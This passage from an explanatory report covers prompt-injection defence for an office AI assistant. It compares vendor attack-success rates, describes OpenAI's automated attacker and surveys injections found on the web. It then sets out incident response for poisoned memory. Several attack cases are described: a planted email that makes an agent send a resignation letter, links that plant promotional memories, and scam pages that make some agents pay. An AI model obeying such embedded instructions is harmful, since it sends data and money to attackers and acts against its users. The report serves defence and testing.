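| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan, December 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because the two companies published different rates for it, possibly because they used different sets of attacks or model settings. Its two rates differ by seven percentage points, far more than the gaps among the first four rows, so the order of those four means little. The gap between those four and the last two rows is much too large for differences in attacks or settings to explain. Kimi and Nemotron have downloadable weights, and a firm running such a model itself must rely much more on containment.

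OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from competitions held no later than April 2026, five months before the model's release. The test shows how Astra handles attacks written for its predecessors. An attacker who studied Astra itself might succeed more often.

Developers also run adaptive tests, but in different ways. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. VentureBeat compared the four large American developers and found that they disclose different benchmarks. Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.8 included 129 of its own browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected accounts, which it has since dropped because recent models pass nearly all of it.

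Developers also choose what to compare a new model with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model's resistance to injection "world class", but objects that Google's safety report switches which older models it compares Argon with so that Argon always comes out ahead. A buyer should look at the rate itself and the test conditions before the improvement over older models.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

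OpenAI builds adaptive attacks into its training. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* explains the method OpenAI used for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. A language model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The model then revises the injection and tries again several times. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for successful attacks, so it improves with practice.

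In one attack found this way, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, it came across the email and sent the letter instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind. The updated agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

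OpenAI now calls its automated attacker GPT-Red. GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, down from 3.77% for the earlier model, roughly a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a factor of three. The two tests count success differently, so the factors aren't directly comparable. Still, a model will probably do best against the kind of attacker that helped to train it, so a firm should give more weight to the outside test.

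Unlike most outsiders, the automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning after every attempt, so it can find weaknesses that they would discover slowly or not at all. Its successes are more informative than its failures, because a person may think of an approach that it never tries.

### Testing the office assistant's safeguards

The consulting firm should test resistance and containment separately. To test resistance, it should give skilled testers a description of every safeguard, a copy of the assistant to practise on and several days to work. Nasr and colleagues also recommend telling human testers about the defences. The firm should record whether the testers reached each goal and how many attempts they made.

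To test containment, the firm can assume that the model has obeyed an injected instruction. An engineer replaces the model with a script that tries each forbidden action, such as emailing a test document to an unlisted address or opening a web address that contains invented client data. The boundary should stop every attempt, and any that succeeds reveals a fault in the software or policy that the engineer can find and fix. The test doesn't require a persuasive injection, and it remains valid when the firm changes models, provided that the tools and policies stay the same.

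In both tests, the firm should check what happened at the sink, for example in the log of a test mail server. Nasr and colleagues warn that a model used to grade the results can be fooled. The firm should also run a set of ordinary tasks with the safeguards on and off, and record how many the assistant completes and how often it asks for confirmation. If a safeguard interrupts employees 30 times a day, they will probably switch it off or approve its requests without reading them.

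### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection may never be completely eliminated, although it was optimistic about reducing the risk. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expressed a similar view that month. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google likewise expects no single "silver bullet". By contrast, the title of Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL paper refers to defeating prompt injections, and *The LLMbda Calculus* offers a proof.

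Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "solved". OpenAI and David C are mainly discussing whether a model can be made to ignore every injected instruction. Nobody has shown that it can, and the results of adaptive testing give little reason to expect it soon. The theorem in *The LLMbda Calculus* holds even if the quarantined model obeys every payload it reads, because the software around the model limits where its output can go. David C's advice to limit the harm a misled model can do is consistent with this.

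People still disagree about how much useful work such a design can cover. Supporters of containment can point to the small loss on AgentDojo and to the many office jobs whose steps are known in advance, such as filing invoices or sending a weekly report. Sceptics can reply that people buy agents for open-ended work, where the next step depends on what the agent has just read. For that work, the designer has to either let outside text influence the plan or have the agent ask the user so often that it saves little time. The proof also depends on the labels and policies being correct, and people will make mistakes in both, as programmers do with prepared statements.

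The evidence favours containment for defined tasks, where the guarantee covers payloads that nobody has written yet, but it doesn't support promising the same guarantee for a general browser agent. Lower attack success rates make such an agent safer, but a rate of 2% within 15 attempts is too high if one success can expose every client's files. The firm could run its routine jobs with fixed plans and keep open-ended browsing in sessions without access to private data.

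### Matching safeguards to the map

The table applies both families to the office assistant's map and adds a row for tool descriptions and instruction files. Every route that ends at a sink where private data is within reach needs at least one measure from the containment column.

| Part of the map | Resistance | Containment | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources: email and calendar invitations | Trained model; classifier on incoming text | Quarantined reader without tools; outside-source label | False claims in a plausible message |
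| Source: shared documents | Trained model; marked text | Limits on who can edit; label based on the editor's account | A false edit from a trusted account |
| Source: web pages | Removal of hidden text; classifier | Logged-out browsing; a list of sites for each task | Visible falsehoods; misuse of a permitted site |
| Sources: tool descriptions and instruction files | Human review | Pinned descriptions; files the agent can't edit | Changed code behind an unchanged description |
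| Store: document index | Search for planted clusters | Human approval of additions; source labels on every chunk | A single well-written false document |
| Store: long-term memory | Warning against saving from documents | Fixed fields; quarantine; tracking of what each entry came from | An entry whose origin the software failed to record |
| Sink: answer window | Model trained to question outside claims | No automatic loading of outside images; check on links that carry data | A wrong answer that the employee acts on |
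| Sink: outgoing email | Written confirmation policy | Permitted readers for each document; recipient limits; confirmation enforced by the application | Wrong content sent to a permitted recipient |
| Sink: web requests | Written confirmation policy | Restricted addresses; no open browsing after reading private data; authorisation checked by the receiving service | An approved site that forwards data or lets an attacker collect it |

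## Detecting attacks in use and removing what they leave behind

Some attacks will get past the safeguards, and the firm then has to notice them and clean up after them. How urgent this is depends partly on what attackers already do outside laboratories. Many people have planted text aimed at AI systems, but published searches have found almost no proof that it has harmed anyone.

### What searches of real email and websites found

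Four companies published searches for attacks in use between February and July 2026. Microsoft (2026) looked for links that plant promotional entries in an assistant's memory, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes injections on websites, and Google searched an archive of the public web. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examines two scam campaigns. All four sell security products, which gives them a reason to present the threat as serious.

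| Publisher | Data searched | Count | Apparent aims | Harm to real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Promotion | None shown |
| Unit 42, March | Its own telemetry, size not given | 12 cases described, no total | Nonsense output, data destruction, approval of scam adverts, payments | None shown |
| Google, April | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | No total; malicious detections rose 32% in three months | Pranks, search promotion, keeping AI away, a little theft and destruction | None shown |
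| Zscaler, July | Not stated | 2 campaigns, 10 linked code repositories | Small payments, promotion of a fake cryptocurrency site | None shown |

The links Microsoft found sit behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that requests a summary and instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools that anyone can add to a website. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether anyone received worse advice.

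These links would also get past a rule that saves memories only from the employee's messages, because the prefilled prompt arrives as one of those messages. The application has to treat prefilled text as outside text.

Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information on which techniques succeed. For example, it rates a page that tells agents to delete their database as critical, even though most agents that read the page have no database to delete. Its most elaborate case is a scam advert for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer. Attempts to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6% of its detections, data destruction 14.2% and moderation bypass 9.5%, but Unit 42 gives no total, so these shares don't show how common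 each type of attack is.

Google's 32% increase from November 2025 to February 2026 has the same problem, since it could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google first searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the context, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Google found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet making large-scale use of the research published in 2025.

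In the first campaign Zscaler describes, a fake documentation page for a Python package contains instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandboxed agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and four paid. In the second campaign, two of the 26 accepted a fake cryptocurrency site as genuine, but none did when they could compare it with the real one. The wallet in the payment scam had received money, but in amounts larger than the $3 requested, so those payments aren't evidence that any agent fell for it.

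Zscaler describes its test results as "measurable real-world impact", but Mascellino's (2026) news report on the findings, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, makes clear that they came from the company's own sandboxed tests. The OECD incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", goes further than Zscaler and reports unauthorised payments and financial losses. Anyone who counts incidents from such summaries will record planted text as successful theft.

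The companies' counts also shouldn't be added together, because a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security vendor Forcepoint, may overlap with them too.

The best estimate of how common planted text is comes from an academic study by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026). *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, the archive Google also used, for 3,963 known phrases. After the researchers reviewed the matches and removed harmless ones, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, and visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 1.8%. Many were attempts to protect content or expose bots, and the most common template was a request for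 random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

All these searches look mainly for known wording in public pages or links, so they miss false statements in private emails and shared documents, a gap that matters to the consulting firm. They also don't show what an agent did after reading the text. Proof of a successful attack would usually be in the victim's own logs, so the lack of documented victims is weak evidence that there are none.

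### Searching the firm's own records

Microsoft supplies searches for administrators who use its Defender security product. Some find links in emails and Teams messages that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". Another finds users who clicked such a link, provided their organization has turned on Microsoft's Safe Links feature.

A match in an email shows only that someone received the link, and a click does not prove that the assistant saved anything, so the investigator has to check the memory itself. The searches go back at most 30 days, but a saved memory may last much longer. To trace an entry it discovers after two months, the firm must already have been exporting these records regularly.

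A keyword search would miss an ordinary-looking email with false bank details. Suppose that on Monday the office assistant reads such an email, which appears to be from a printing supplier, and saves a preference to pay the supplier using a new account. Two summaries it writes later in the week repeat the account number. On Thursday the assistant fills in a payment form, and the finance system blocks the payment because the account number doesn't match the supplier's record.

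The firm should then, in this order, stop the sinks, preserve the logs, find the first exposure, list every store the assistant wrote to afterwards, remove the false entry and everything derived from it, revoke credentials, and replay typical tasks.

### Stop the sinks and preserve the logs

The firm should first turn off payments, outgoing email and web requests for this employee's assistant, including any scheduled tasks. It should do the same for colleagues' assistants until someone has checked the shared document index. If an earlier payment went through, the firm should call its bank immediately, because cleaning the memory won't bring the money back.

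It should also stop writes to memory and the index. Otherwise, if an employee asks the assistant about the supplier, that session could load the false entry and save another copy.

Before deleting anything, an administrator should copy the logs, the memory, the index and the original email with its full headers. These copies contain the payload, so the administrator should store them where no agent can read them. The same applies to the incident report, which the firm can keep out of the document index. Unit 42 instead added a notice to its own article telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

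### Trace back to the email, then forward

The assistant's logs might contain these records:

| Time | Log | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:10 | Session | The assistant opened the email while summarising the inbox |
| Monday 9:12 | Memory | It saved the payment preference with the email in its context |
| Tuesday 16:00 | Index | It filed a summary of suppliers with the preference in its context |
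| Wednesday 17:30 | Memory | It saved a summary of open tasks with the preference in its context |
| Thursday 10:05 | Tools | It filled in the payment form after loading Wednesday's summary |

The investigator works backwards from the payment form to Wednesday's summary, then to Monday's preference, and then to the email. This identifies the first exposure but misses Tuesday's summary, which played no part in the payment. To find that summary, the investigator has to work forwards from the email and list everything the assistant wrote while the email, or anything derived from it, was in its context.

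Tuesday's summary is the more dangerous of the two because every employee's assistant searches the index. The retrieval log shows which colleagues' sessions loaded the summary. The investigator then has to check what those sessions wrote and sent, including customer records, calendar entries and emails.

This trace depends on three kinds of record: an identifier for every text that entered the context, the old and new versions of every stored entry, and the full inputs of every tool call. The software around the model should create these records, since a misled model could leave something out. Lineage tracking, as in MemLineage, would already link each entry to its parents. Without such links, the investigator can list everything written since Monday morning and search it for the account number, but that search would miss a note that says only to use the supplier's new bank details.

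### Why deleting the email or the entry can fail

The saved preference remains if the firm deletes only the email. Deleting only the preference leaves the two summaries, and the assistant may reread the email and save a new preference. Lin and colleagues list other places where traces of one item can survive, including conversation logs, search indexes and lessons the agent has drawn from experience. An open session can also keep using a summary or plan loaded before the deletion.

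Skills are harder to clean because an agent may use one skill to produce the next. In a study that Lin and colleagues describe, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Deleting everything derived from a source can also remove a lot of good information. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, which makes all recorded descendants of a deleted source unreadable. Deleting 1% of the turns in ten long conversations made 73.0% of the derived memories unreadable when the system had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. The agent's score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries.

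These results come from a small model and few conversations, but the reason for the difference should apply more widely. A summary of a whole session depends on everything in that session, so one bad email contaminates the whole summary. The firm can make later clean-up easier by having the assistant write short notes from a few sources each. In this case, the firm should delete both contaminated summaries and replace them with new ones written from the remaining sources, so that employees still have summaries to use.

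### Roll back or delete selectively

The firm can restore a memory snapshot from before the email arrived, or delete only the contaminated entries. Suppose the assistant saved 40 memory entries between Monday and Thursday, and two contain the false account number. Restoring Sunday's snapshot would remove those two but also discard 38 good entries. It would also leave Tuesday's summary in place unless the firm rolled back the index too.

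A rollback removes even the contaminated entries that the investigator failed to find. But the snapshot must predate the first exposure, or the rollback will restore the false entry. It can also restore information the firm has since deleted for privacy reasons, or access it has withdrawn. Lin and colleagues therefore require a rollback to apply current deletions and access rules to the restored memory.

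Selective deletion keeps the good entries but depends on tracing all the bad ones. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *MemSecBench* that asking the agent to do it is unreliable. They poisoned the memories of two agents, using four memory systems and three models, then gave every agent the same general clean-up request without identifying the bad memory. On average, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases and preserved all the required good memories in 62.5%, but did both in only 56.1%.

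No memory system was best in every set-up. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, this kind of repair succeeded in 93% of cases on OpenClaw but only 24% on HERMES. Chen and colleagues tested the clean-up immediately after the poisoning, before later sessions could add copies, so clean-up may be harder after several weeks. An administrator who knows which entries to remove would probably do better, and should delete them directly instead of asking the agent to do it.

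Sometimes correcting a saved entry is better than deleting it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a supplier's document gives payment instructions valid only until 30 June, and the agent saves them without the date. If the instructions had been genuine, restoring the date would have fixed the entry.

For the office assistant, selective deletion is better if the logs are complete. If they have gaps, the firm should restore Sunday's snapshots of both stores, then add back any entries from that week whose sources it can verify.

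### What current products let people inspect and undo

Few products offer everything this clean-up needs. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the undo functions of several developer tools. The table combines that comparison with Microsoft's description of its own products.

| Product | Who uses it | What they can inspect or undo | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Users | View saved memories, delete them one by one or turn memory off | Copies in files and other stores |
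| Microsoft Defender | Administrators | Search for suspicious links and clicks | Whether the assistant saved anything |
| Google's Vertex AI Memory Revisions | Developers | Return one memory to an earlier version | Other memories derived from it |
| Rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit | Developers | Return one session to an earlier point | Data shared between sessions, and outside systems |
| OpenAI Agents SDK Sessions | Developers | Remove recent items from a conversation's history | Long-term memory |

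A Copilot user could find and delete Monday's preference in the settings, but the list of memories would not show them a summary stored in the firm's document index. Among open-source memory systems, according to Lin and colleagues, the published design of MemOS includes sources, versions, snapshots and rollback, while Mem0's specifies no rollback procedure.

ChronoMem, which Su and colleagues built on Google's kit, saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write and logs the changes. A user can describe the earlier state they want in ordinary language, and the system searches for the matching version. An investigator who knows when the email arrived should select the version by its identifier instead, because the search could choose the wrong one. ChronoMem does not undo actions outside the memory, such as a payment or a sent message.

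### Revoke credentials and replay typical tasks

The tool log shows which passwords, access tokens or keys the assistant could have disclosed. If it shows that one has left the firm, the firm should revoke it immediately, without waiting for the earlier steps. It should issue replacements only after the clean-up, because a payload still in memory could leak the new ones. In this example the email contained only a false account number, so there may be no credential to revoke. After an attack like TrapDoor, which targeted credentials, revoking them would be one of the most urgent steps.

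The firm should then replay typical tasks in new sessions, with payments and email going to a test system. The employee's assistant should prepare a payment to the printing supplier and summarise the open tasks. A colleague's assistant should answer a question about suppliers, because it may retrieve something from the index that the first assistant does not.

A correct answer doesn't prove the false entry is gone, because the search may have missed a surviving copy. Lin and colleagues distinguish what ordinary retrieval finds from what a reader could recover from everything that remains. The tester should therefore also search the stores directly for the account number and descriptions of the change. As in the memory tests, the firm should run the same tasks on an account that never received the email.

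The firm can then turn the sinks back on, starting with those that can do the least damage. It should repeat the payment task after a week of normal use, because by then a new summary could include a copy that the search missed.
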